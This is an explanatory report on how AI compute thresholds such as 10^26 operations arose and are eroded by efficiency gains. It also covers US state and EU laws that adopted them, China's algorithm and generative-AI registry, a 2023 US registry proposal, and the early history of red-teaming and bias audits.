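She proposed replacing the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically, as the European Union's poverty line does by following the median income. Regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on several measures of risk as well as compute. This would give them a predictable amount of work. But a company planning a training run could not know whether its model would land in that group, because that would depend on what its competitors built. Like a rising threshold, a ranking could also miss dangerous models. A model that was alarming in 2024 could drop out of the top 10%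 by 2027 while remaining just as dangerous.

### DeepSeek and the newer estimates

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that matched or beat the original GPT-4 on many tests. DeepSeek reported that V3 used 37 billion of its parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about one-thirtieth of the order's main threshold, so an American company could have trained the same model without reaching it.

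V3 was roughly as efficient as the earlier measurements implied, although it caused a shock. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4, released 21 months before V3, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, so V3 needed less than a third as much compute. This means the compute needed halved about every 13 months or faster, well within the range that Erdil and Besiroglu had found for image recognition. V3's famous price of under $6 million covered only the final training run, not the earlier research.

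Estimates for language models have since moved in two directions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on one scale of ability and compared the results with each model's training compute. Its central estimate was that efficiency among the most efficient models improved ninefold a year, so the compute needed for a given ability halved in less than four months. At that rate, an ability that needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.4 × 10^23 three years later. But the estimates ranged from threefold to 40-fold a year, or from 27-fold to 64,000-fold over three years. A range that wide would make it very hard for an official to write an adjustment for efficiency into law.

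In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked who benefits from more efficient algorithms. They started from an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which means the compute needed for the same performance halved about every nine months. When they removed modern improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Including other researchers' results still explained a gain of less than 100-fold.

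Most of the missing gain seemed to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was about 8 times as efficient as an older type of network at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. They extrapolated from models with under 30 million parameters to large ones, so the exact share is uncertain.

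If they are right, hobbyists have gained much less from better algorithms than the headline figures suggest, and the access effect is weaker for the smallest developers. This does little to ease concern about a threshold of 10^26, because the developers most likely to escape it are companies training at around 10^25, where the gains are large.

### From training models to running them

The executive order based its threshold on the number of operations used to train a model. Since OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, developers have also made models more capable by letting them reason longer each time they answer, which uses compute after training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, thought this could make training-compute thresholds fail altogether.

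Earlier research suggested that using ten times as much compute to answer a question often helps as much as training with somewhere between 3 and 10 times as much. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten in training + 0.7 × extra powers of ten in running

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual compute per answer would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, close to a model trained with 10^27. By the same rule, a model trained with 10^25 operations would need about 27 times the usual compute per answer to match one trained with 10^26.

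This works best for problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop helping after a while. It is also expensive, because someone has to pay again for every answer. A company with millions of customers would notice a 27-fold increase, but a criminal who needs one working cyberattack might accept it. Ord pointed out, though, that a stolen model is less valuable if the thief has to pay these costs.

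Ord considered counting the compute used to run a model toward the threshold but saw a serious problem. The same model would be above the threshold for a customer who had it reason for an hour and below it for one who wanted a quick reply, so the rule would again regulate uses rather than models. He suggested a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models later trained to benefit from long reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released in January 2025, would have exceeded it, as would many others, so officials would again have to examine a large number of models.

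*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists two further ways to stay under a threshold. The first is fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model and typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. The second is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The developer of the large model would still have to report, so distillation is a much smaller problem for a reporting duty than for efforts to stop the large model's abilities from spreading.

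### Warning officials or stopping a capability

How much these efficiency gains weaken a threshold depends on the duty attached to it. A reporting duty like the one in section 4.2 can still be useful when many capable models fall below the threshold, because its main purpose is to tell officials what the largest developers are about to train. It would fail if new dangers began to appear first in models trained with relatively little compute, or if companies stopped enlarging their training runs and spent the money on running models instead. Even a partial change of either kind would make the reports less informative.

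Prohibitions, such as the proposed international bans on training runs above 10^27 operations, are far more vulnerable to efficiency gains. Even at the slower rate, with the compute needed halving every 16 months, a developer could reach the forbidden level of ability after three years with about 2 × 10^26 operations, without breaking the agreement. Licensing has the same weakness if only large runs need a licence. An agency could refuse permission for the first model that gives real help with biological weapons, and a few years later a smaller company could build an equally capable model without having to apply.

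## Where did the figure of 10^26 operations come from?

Executive Order 14110 gave no reason for setting its main threshold at 10^26 operations, but documents from the preceding months show how the number developed. The number appears most often in congressional testimony by staff of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. RAND also helped the White House draft the order, but there is no public evidence of who put the number into it.

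### The first lines, March and April 2023

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House until 2022. On 8 March 2023, he told a Senate committee that the government should consider tracking high-performance computers and what people used them for (Matheny 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). He did not suggest an amount of computing power.

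In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April, Matheny proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations" and models with more than 100 billion parameters. The aim was to keep advanced AI away from "bad actors". He made the proposal less than five months after ChatGPT's release and six months before the executive order.

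Luke Muehlhauser of the foundation Open Philanthropy had published his list of 12 policy ideas two days earlier. He wanted export controls on frontier models, and suggested defining such models by their capabilities or, more simply, by a compute budget, for example "as much compute as $1 billion can buy today". He also wanted licences for large clusters of chips and for developing frontier models.

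On Jack Clark's later assumptions, under which 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, a billion dollars would buy roughly 1.4 × 10^27 operations. It would have bought fewer in April 2023, when chips were more expensive to use, but Muehlhauser's threshold was still probably several times higher than the order's.

Muehlhauser wrote that none of the ideas were original to him and that, as far as he knew, none were ready for immediate use. He said experts had begun drafting details for most of them, but he did not include those details.

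### The unsigned licensing memo

One such draft may be *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an undated and unsigned memo posted as a Google document. It uses the same three numbers as Matheny's April testimony. It links to a scientific paper from April 2023 and mentions a "recent" federal request for comments on AI accountability, which came out that month. Its description of LLaMA as Meta's most recent powerful model went out of date in July, when Meta released Llama 2. The memo therefore probably dates from between April and July.

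The memo's plan would require licences at three stages:

1. *Hardware.* Officials would track the most capable AI chips, such as the H100, and anyone gathering more than about 1,000 would need a licence. The owner would have to protect the chips from hackers and report any very large training run on them.
2. *Creation.* A developer would need a licence for a training run of more than 10^27 bit operations, an amount "just beyond the current frontier". To get one, the developer would have to use methods that made the model less likely to reveal nuclear secrets, design biological or cyber weapons, or escape like a computer worm.
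3. *Proliferation.* After an independent evaluation, the developer would need another licence to release the model. The conditions would be lighter for a chatbot on the company's own servers, which the company could fix later, than for weights that anyone could download and modify.

Each stage was meant to support the one after it. Anybody can upload a file anonymously, so officials could not control releases without knowing who was creating powerful models. They could not know that if developers had access to undeclared chips. Muehlhauser made a similar argument about "undeclared compute". A developer might still split a training run into pieces too small to need a licence, so the third stage would apply to powerful models regardless of how developers had trained them.

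The 100-billion-parameter threshold was a simple test for this last stage. A few dozen existing models exceeded it, but LLaMA, whose leak the memo used as a warning, did not. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters, so it would have needed no licence for release.

The order required reports on clusters and training runs, which correspond to the first two stages. It had no equivalent of the third stage and required no licences. The memo also suggested several legal routes, including the power the order later used to collect reports.

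### Who wrote the memo?

The memo has much in common with RAND's public statements. At a House hearing in June, Matheny suggested that federal contracts with computing companies should require safety testing by those companies' customers too. He compared this to the Common Rule, which governs research on human subjects, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memo makes the same proposal and the same comparison.

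In August, Matheny argued in the Washington Post for oversight of three parts of the AI supply chain: hardware, training and deployment. These are the memo's three stages under slightly different names. According to a summary in RAND's *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023), his article also cited the leak of Meta's model as a warning.

The closest match came in September from Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had also worked in the White House. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) warned senators that AI could speed up the spread of several kinds of weapons, "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived". The memo contains the same list, word for word.

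A match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one text almost certainly drew on the other, or both drew on a third. But anyone who receives a policy memo can reuse its sentences, so the match connects the memo to RAND's work without showing who wrote the memo.

### Converting bit operations

Neither Matheny's testimony nor the memo explains what a bit operation is. The likeliest answer comes from the chip export rules of October 2022, which multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. If the memo's figure works in the same way, one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, and one on 8-bit numbers counts as 8:

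10^27 ÷ 16 ≈ 6.3 × 10^25 operations

10^27 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations

Both results are close to 10^26. Matheny did not explain why he changed his figure in June from 10^27 bit operations to 10^26 operations, but he may simply have converted it to a more familiar unit and rounded it.

A bit operation could also mean each tiny step inside the chip. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by long multiplication takes about 16 × 16 = 256 of these steps, which would put the threshold at only 4 × 10^24 operations. GPT-4 had already exceeded that, using more than 10^25.

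The memo put the cost of such a run at more than $10 million. On Clark's assumptions about chip prices and efficiency, 10^27 bit operations would cost about $87 million, so the memo's figure was correct as a minimum but too low to help a company set a budget.

The threshold for clusters was also much stricter than the threshold for training. A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need almost five years to perform 10^27 bit operations. Many companies would have needed a hardware licence for clusters that could not realistically have trained a model large enough to need a creation licence.

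### 10^26 appears

The figure of 10^26 had appeared on LessWrong by spring 2023, in a proposal to ban larger training runs. The last post in *Slowing AI*, a series on the forum, suggests that the American government cap training compute, for example at 10^26 FLOP in 2023, doubling every year. *AI policy ideas*, a reading list on the same forum, dates the post to 9 May 2023. The author was probably Zach Stein-Perlman, whose name is on other posts from the series in the forum's index page, *Slowing Down AI*.

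That ceiling would have started well above the compute used to train existing models. But compute for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, twice as fast as the ceiling. If that had continued, developers would have reached the ceiling in a little over two years.

Matheny's written testimony to the House science committee on 22 June, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), again proposed reports on clusters of more than 1,000 chips and models with more than 100 billion parameters, but now set the reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations. When he summarised the proposal aloud, he mentioned only the threshold for training runs. The written testimony is the earliest known document with a firm date to propose reports on training runs above 10^26 operations.

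*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July and gave a figure of 10^26 operations in a footnote, describing it as more than any existing model had used. On 19 September Alstott suggested the same threshold and described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before".

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was therefore nearly five times higher:

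10^26 ÷ (2.1 × 10^25) ≈ 4.8

This suggests that the number was simply the first power of ten above the largest model anyone knew about. The memo, the footnote and Alstott's testimony all compare their thresholds with existing models, and none derives its threshold from an estimate of danger.

Setting the threshold just above GPT-4's training compute was practical because no company would have to report a model it had already released, and officials would learn about the next generation in time to prepare. But it also made the number depend on how much compute OpenAI had happened to use. If OpenAI had used ten times as much, the same reasoning would have produced 10^27, even if the abilities that worried officials had appeared in much smaller models.

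The table compares the proposals with the order. It leaves out the memo, whose numbers are those of Matheny's April testimony.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Line for training | Line for clusters | What would happen above the training line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Muehlhauser | What $1 billion could buy | "Large masses" of chips | Export controls on the model |
| 19 April | Matheny | 10^27 bit operations | 1,000 chips | Report |
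| 9 May | *Slowing AI* | 10^26 operations, doubling yearly | None | Ban |
| 22 June | Matheny | 10^26 operations | 1,000 chips | Report |
| 19 September | Alstott | 10^26 operations | 10,000 chips | Security rules and independent assessment |
| 30 October | Executive order | 10^26 operations | 10^20 operations per second | Report |

### Alstott's cluster and the order's

Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, but his threshold for clusters was much lower. Ten thousand H100s have a combined peak speed of about 10^19 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a tenth of the order's threshold, or a fifth with 8-bit numbers. Alstott specified only "advanced AI chips", and the same number of older chips would fall further below the order's threshold. Ten thousand chips just at the limit of the 2022 export rules would give about 3 × 10^18 operations per second.

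Alstott's rule would have covered the machine with 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud division had announced, but the order's rule did not. Both of the order's main thresholds, including the one for clusters, were set above anything that existed at the time.

A smaller cluster can train a very large model if it runs for longer. Alstott's 10,000 H100s, at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months. A cluster at the order's threshold would take about a month. The order's higher threshold therefore exempted more cluster owners from reporting, including some whose machines could have trained a reportable model within a year.

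The order also placed lighter duties on developers than Alstott had proposed, requiring only reports. Alstott wanted developers using more than 10^26 operations to protect their models from theft and undergo an independent assessment, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. The assessment would begin before training and continue until release, and the government could hold back a model that was not safe enough. He also wanted the owners of large clusters to have adequate cybersecurity and to check the identity of any customer running a very large computation.

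### The evidence on drafting

Politico published the main public account of RAND's part in the order. It reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duties. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarised the story and quoted RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, who described RAND's job as researching important topics and sharing the results.

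Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made stronger allegations in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published that September, writing that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in the drafting. RAND acknowledged a smaller role. According to the letter, Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND was helping, and a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

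Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony, which is an exaggeration. The order covered most of the same subjects, including the screening of synthetic DNA, which accounted for two of the six. But it did not give officials the power to hold back unsafe models, which was probably Alstott's most demanding recommendation.

The letter's claims about RAND's motives are even weaker. Cruz alleged that the order served large AI companies and continued a government campaign to censor social media. As evidence of RAND's ties to those companies, he cited Matheny's place on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic and $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 for work on AI risks. Those ties were fair to question, but they do not show that anyone chose 10^26 to please a company. The reports required by section 4.2 of the order also gave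 officials no control over what people could post online.

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, though Cruz called it the charitable arm of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Moskovitz had also been a major early investor in Anthropic. If the foundation had been passing its preferred threshold to RAND, one might expect the number on Muehlhauser's list to match Matheny's, since Muehlhauser worked for the foundation and published his list two days before Matheny testified. But Muehlhauser used a different unit and a much higher threshold. He also presented the list as his own opinion.

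Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law show that Matheny, while working at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan, who later became Biden's special adviser on AI. Both came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded with money from Open Philanthropy. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had broken no rules and reported only to Biden and his senior aides. The Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them.

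In a public interview transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said he had been convinced of computing power's importance to AI since before he entered government. His 2020 paper on the "AI triad" supports this, so RAND did not need to persuade him. He also named himself among the officials whose thinking led to the 2022 chip controls. None of this shows who chose the threshold.

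The 10^26 figure still most likely reached the order through RAND. Its president had publicly proposed reports on runs of that size four months earlier, and its staff then helped draft the order. But the White House did not adopt all of RAND's public proposals unchanged. The order's threshold for clusters was at least five times higher than Alstott's, and its definition of a dual-use model started at "tens of billions" of parameters rather than 100 billion. The drafters could also have taken 10^26 from *Frontier AI Regulation*, which probably influenced the order too.

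### The thresholds that followed

The European Union set a lower threshold. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed the order, and set the threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations. This probably covered GPT-4, which was already on the market, while the American threshold would apply only to later models. A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

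US state bills adopted the 10^26 figure from the federal order. California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in the order. The shared wording is clearer evidence of borrowing than exists for any earlier step. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down.

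SB 1047 also required the training to cost more than $100 million, so the amount of computation needed to qualify would have risen as computing became cheaper. On Clark's estimate, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which means a run of exactly 10^26 would not have been covered. If chips' performance per dollar doubles every two years, the same money buys about 5.7 × 10^26 operations after four years. The cost requirement would have kept smaller developers outside the law, but it would also have exempted increasingly capable models.

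Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 kept the figure of 10^26 but dropped the cost condition, and it counts operations used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety plan, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects small companies more directly than a cost condition, but it also exempts small companies with dangerous models from those duties.

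New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also setting thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| Law | Line for training | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Duties in force since August 2025 |
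| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The threshold of 10^26 operations was nearly five times GPT-4's estimated training compute when it was set, and by the end of 2026 it was more than three years old. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

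## Was China's 2022 algorithm registry a model for registering AI systems?

The American thresholds of 10^26 operations were based on how much computation went into a model. China had already begun registering algorithms based on their potential to influence public opinion. From 1 March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, internet companies had to file details of such algorithms, and the government later applied the same duty to generative AI. In July 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a proposal for a national registry of large models, an idea that could have come from China.

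### The filing rules of March 2022

The Chinese rules apply to recommendation algorithms, which they define broadly. The full text, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, covers algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter search results, or dispatch work, for example by matching a food order with a courier.

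Only providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" had to file. The rules do not define these phrases, but they roughly mean services that can shape what many people think or bring them together to act. Filing had three steps:

1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider sent the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, its name, the type of algorithm, the form and field of the service, a self-assessment report and the text it proposed to make public.
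2. If the papers were complete, officials had 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If something was missing, they refused and explained why.
3. The provider displayed the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published information.

Officials could warn a company that failed to file and order it to do so. If it refused, or the case was serious, they could suspend updates to its service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, then about $1,600 to $16,000. The fine was trivial for a company the size of Alibaba, but a suspension could do more harm, because a news app that could not add new stories would soon lose its readers.

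Formally, this was registration, because the service was already running and officials could refuse a filing only if it was incomplete. The same providers also had to assess the security of their services, and regulators could run their own assessments and order corrections.

The rules required providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", but also to let users switch off personalised recommendations, protect couriers' pay and stop unfairly charging customers different prices based on their habits. Reuters' *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022) described the rules as part of a wider crackdown on technology companies, which state media had accused of invading users' privacy and influencing their choices. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) also found that China's AI rules had mostly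 domestic origins, including face-swap apps and investigative journalism.

### Weibo's entry on the first list

The filing website opened on the day the rules took effect, and the public could search it, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* dates the CAC's first list to 12 August. Of the 30 algorithms on it, 17 personalised content, four ranked it, four handled searches and three dispatched deliveries or predicted their arrival. The other two were in the category for generating content. One turned speech into text. The other, from the video app Kuaishou, used a generative model to edit people's photos and videos, so the registry included generative AI three months before ChatGPT came out.

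The law firm Linklaters had expected companies to file algorithms mostly for news and similar services, but its *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed* pointed out that the 24 companies had also filed algorithms for recommending jobs and delivering food. Either the companies wanted to look obedient or local officials were reading the rule broadly. A company can calculate whether it has used 10^26 operations, but it has no similar way to determine whether a job recommendation algorithm meets the rule's test of being able to mobilise society.

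The seventh entry on the official list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), is for "hot search", the ranking of popular topics on the social network Weibo. It gives the type of algorithm (ranking and selection), the company's name, the products that use it and a filing number. The stated purpose is to rank popular content using data on what people search for, discuss and share. A longer public filing, which Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined for the Carnegie Endowment, adds a formula:

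score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du thought someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this. The description does not explain how Weibo measures any of the four quantities, so nobody could use it to calculate a topic's score. Tencent was more candid about its news ranking. Its entry on the list says the algorithm orders stories through "intervention strategies".

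The government received more information than the public did. Sheehan and Du found in screenshots from the registry's user manual that companies had to name every training dataset and its source, declare any use of biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. They found no sign that companies had to hand over their code, though some observers had assumed they did. Bloomberg's *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022) warned that the filings might eventually compromise trade secrets, but reported that the regulator was asking only for basic information at that stage.

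### From filing to approval

In January 2023 the duty to file spread to "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for technology that produces artificial text, voices, images and video. 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, that both the company offering such a service and the company supplying its technology must file. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its own chatbot and once for the version it supplied to businesses. European governments were still arguing over how to divide duties between a model's developer and its customers.

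The rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. They used the same trigger and referred back to the 2022 filing procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that in practice officials added a second, much stricter procedure. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024.

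Under the new procedure, a company gives officials test accounts before it launches a public chatbot. It also submits its own safety assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy differed on whether this system amounted to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices, without obtaining a licence. Sheehan wrote that officials treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The interviews mostly support Sheehan on public chatbots, while Zhang's description fits the original filing, which was still largely a formality.

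A company can't formally fail, since it can always change its model and try again, but it may have to wait a long time to launch. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens because the government publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the news site 36kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had registered. About 60 of the rest came from research institutions, which may never have wanted to release them to the public, so not all of the unregistered models were waiting to register.

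More recent evidence also points towards approval. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, which is still longer than the 30 working days in the 2022 rules. When Apple's AI features for China cleared the process that summer, Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) treated the result as permission to launch. The state-run China Daily also described the features as approved in *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026), and The News International's *Tim Cook announces major Apple Intelligence update for China* (2026) mentioned years of regulatory delay.

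The delays have not kept the list short:

| Date | Generative AI services filed |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 |

The first three figures are from Cui (2025) and the fourth is from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The last is from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November. The notice also counts 955 applications that need only register with a local office because they run on a model someone else has already filed.

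### Social influence and computing power

China's 2022 rules and the reporting duty in section 4.2 of the American order had little in common beyond making companies give information to a government:

| | China's filing rules of 2022 | Section 4.2 of the US order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Control over online information, protection of users | National defence, safe and reliable AI |
| Trigger | A service that can shape opinion or mobilise people | A dual-use foundation model, by default above 10^26 operations |
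| Timing | Within 10 working days of launch | While the developer plans and trains the model |
| Information | Use, type of algorithm, training datasets, self-assessment | Training plans, security, control of the weights, red-team results |
| Consequence | A public entry and number | None for the model's release |

A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and let only its own researchers use it would have had to report to the Department of Commerce under the American order. The Chinese rules would not have applied, because the company offered no service to the public. A news app with a tiny recommendation algorithm would have had to file in China but would not have had to report under the American order.

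An advantage of the Chinese trigger over a compute threshold is that better algorithms do not make it outdated. A chatbot with millions of users can influence opinion even if training it took little computation. Regulators have kept the trigger, and a draft revision of China's general internet rules would require security assessments for services that meet it, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). But the trigger applies only to public services, so officials may learn nothing about a dangerous model while its developer uses it internally or a thief copies it.

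The Chinese registry was ready-made by the test used here, because its purpose, instrument, trigger and legal basis were all written down before ChatGPT's release. The legal basis included China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. But a government worried about biological weapons could have reused only the instrument.

### Censorship and regulatory skill

Critics see the registry mainly as a tool of censorship. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the campaign group Human Rights in China, argues that the government increasingly builds political requirements into the design and operation of AI systems. There is good evidence for this. Chatbots' answers must reflect "core socialist values", companies submit their lists of blocked keywords, and everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected officials to focus on content when testing models.

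Sheehan and Du agreed that the registry reinforced the Communist Party's power to decide what counts as a risk, but they also saw it as a way for officials to learn. Before the registry, they wrote, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". The CAC could learn what to ask next even from a thin filing. Outsiders had called China's early attempts to control the internet clumsy and futile too, but the government gradually made them work.

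Sheehan and Du's prediction has held up well so far. Within two years of the first list, officials or their contractors were testing chatbots before launch and sending them back for changes. The CAC had not been certain to learn this quickly. Sheehan and Du mentioned a report that employees of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to officials. One lawyer also told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering full reviews only for riskier models.

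The two views are compatible, because much of what officials learned was how to censor a chatbot. Bit Wise suggested that the power to block a launch might later help China govern the dangers of frontier models. The test accounts and repeated rounds of correction would be useful for that, but officials who can spot a forbidden political answer would still need other experts to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen more infectious.

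### The American proposal of July 2023

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly similarly argued that running a registry would give civil servants expertise for later rules. They wrote that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. Hadfield had proposed licensing private regulators in 2019, Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

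Their registry would cover large generative models above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above GPT-4. Size could mean parameters or training compute, but they gave no figure for either. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, without handing over the model itself. An office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry, and they thought existing laws, such as export control laws, might be enough to begin.

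They also wanted to make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so a hospital or bank would ask a supplier for proof of registration before buying its services. This was much tougher than section 4.2, which put no duty on a model's customers. Officials could also remove a developer from the registry for giving false information, and its customers would presumably have to stop using the model.

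Hadfield and her co-authors expected nearly everyone who registered to be harmless. They argued that the registry would help the police by exposing people who tried to avoid it. That works for a company that sells a large model openly, because customers and competitors can notice that the model isn't registered. The registry would do little about a criminal who runs a stolen copy in private. *AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues including Hadfield, developed the plan further. Under its version, developers would report qualifying models before releasing them to the public.

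The 2023 article does not mention China's registry. The precedents it cites are the registration of companies, securities brokers, firms that handle nuclear material and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The only foreign AI law it discusses is the European Union's draft AI Act, which would have put details of foundation models in a public database, but the authors preferred to keep commercial details secret.

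They could easily have known about the Chinese system. Stanford's DigiChina project published an English translation of the draft rules, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), on the day the CAC released them. Carnegie published Sheehan and Du's analysis while Cuéllar was its president, seven months before it published the American proposal. They might also have had a political reason not to credit a Chinese censor with the idea when addressing an American audience, so their silence does not show whether they drew on the Chinese system.

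The designs are better evidence, and they point to parallel development. One might expect a plan copied from the Chinese system to include a public filing number, a self-assessment or a trigger based on influence over public opinion, but this plan has none of these. It is much closer to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which appeared the same month, suggested registering frontier models and also had Hadfield as an author. The reporting duty in the executive order likewise had closer American precedents in Matheny's testimony and the 1997 requirement to notify Commerce about computer exports.

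## Where did the idea of outside testing before release come from?

The American registry proposed in July 2023 would have relied on developers' own reports about their models. Outside testing lets someone else check those reports, ideally before the public can use the model. Altman had suggested in 2015 that companies show regulators what their systems could do, but the methods companies and researchers were using by 2023 came mostly from computer security, research on biased algorithms and OpenAI's cautious release of an earlier model.

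### Red teams and bias audits

Red-teaming comes from computer security, where testers try to break into an organisation's systems before criminals do. A growing number of AI companies had red teams by 2020, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), the Brundage and Avin report that also made recommendations on hardware. But developers were still in the early stages of learning how to do it well, and few employed people who knew how to attack an AI system.

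Researchers who audited algorithms for bias usually worked without an invitation from the companies they tested. An early audit named three companies whose programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested those companies and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which both did significantly worse. Amazon's program misjudged 8.66% of faces overall and 31.37% of darker-skinned women's faces, while Kairos's misjudged 6.60% and 22.50%. The better results of the companies already named suggest that public embarrassment gets companies to improve their products, although these products were on sale throughout.

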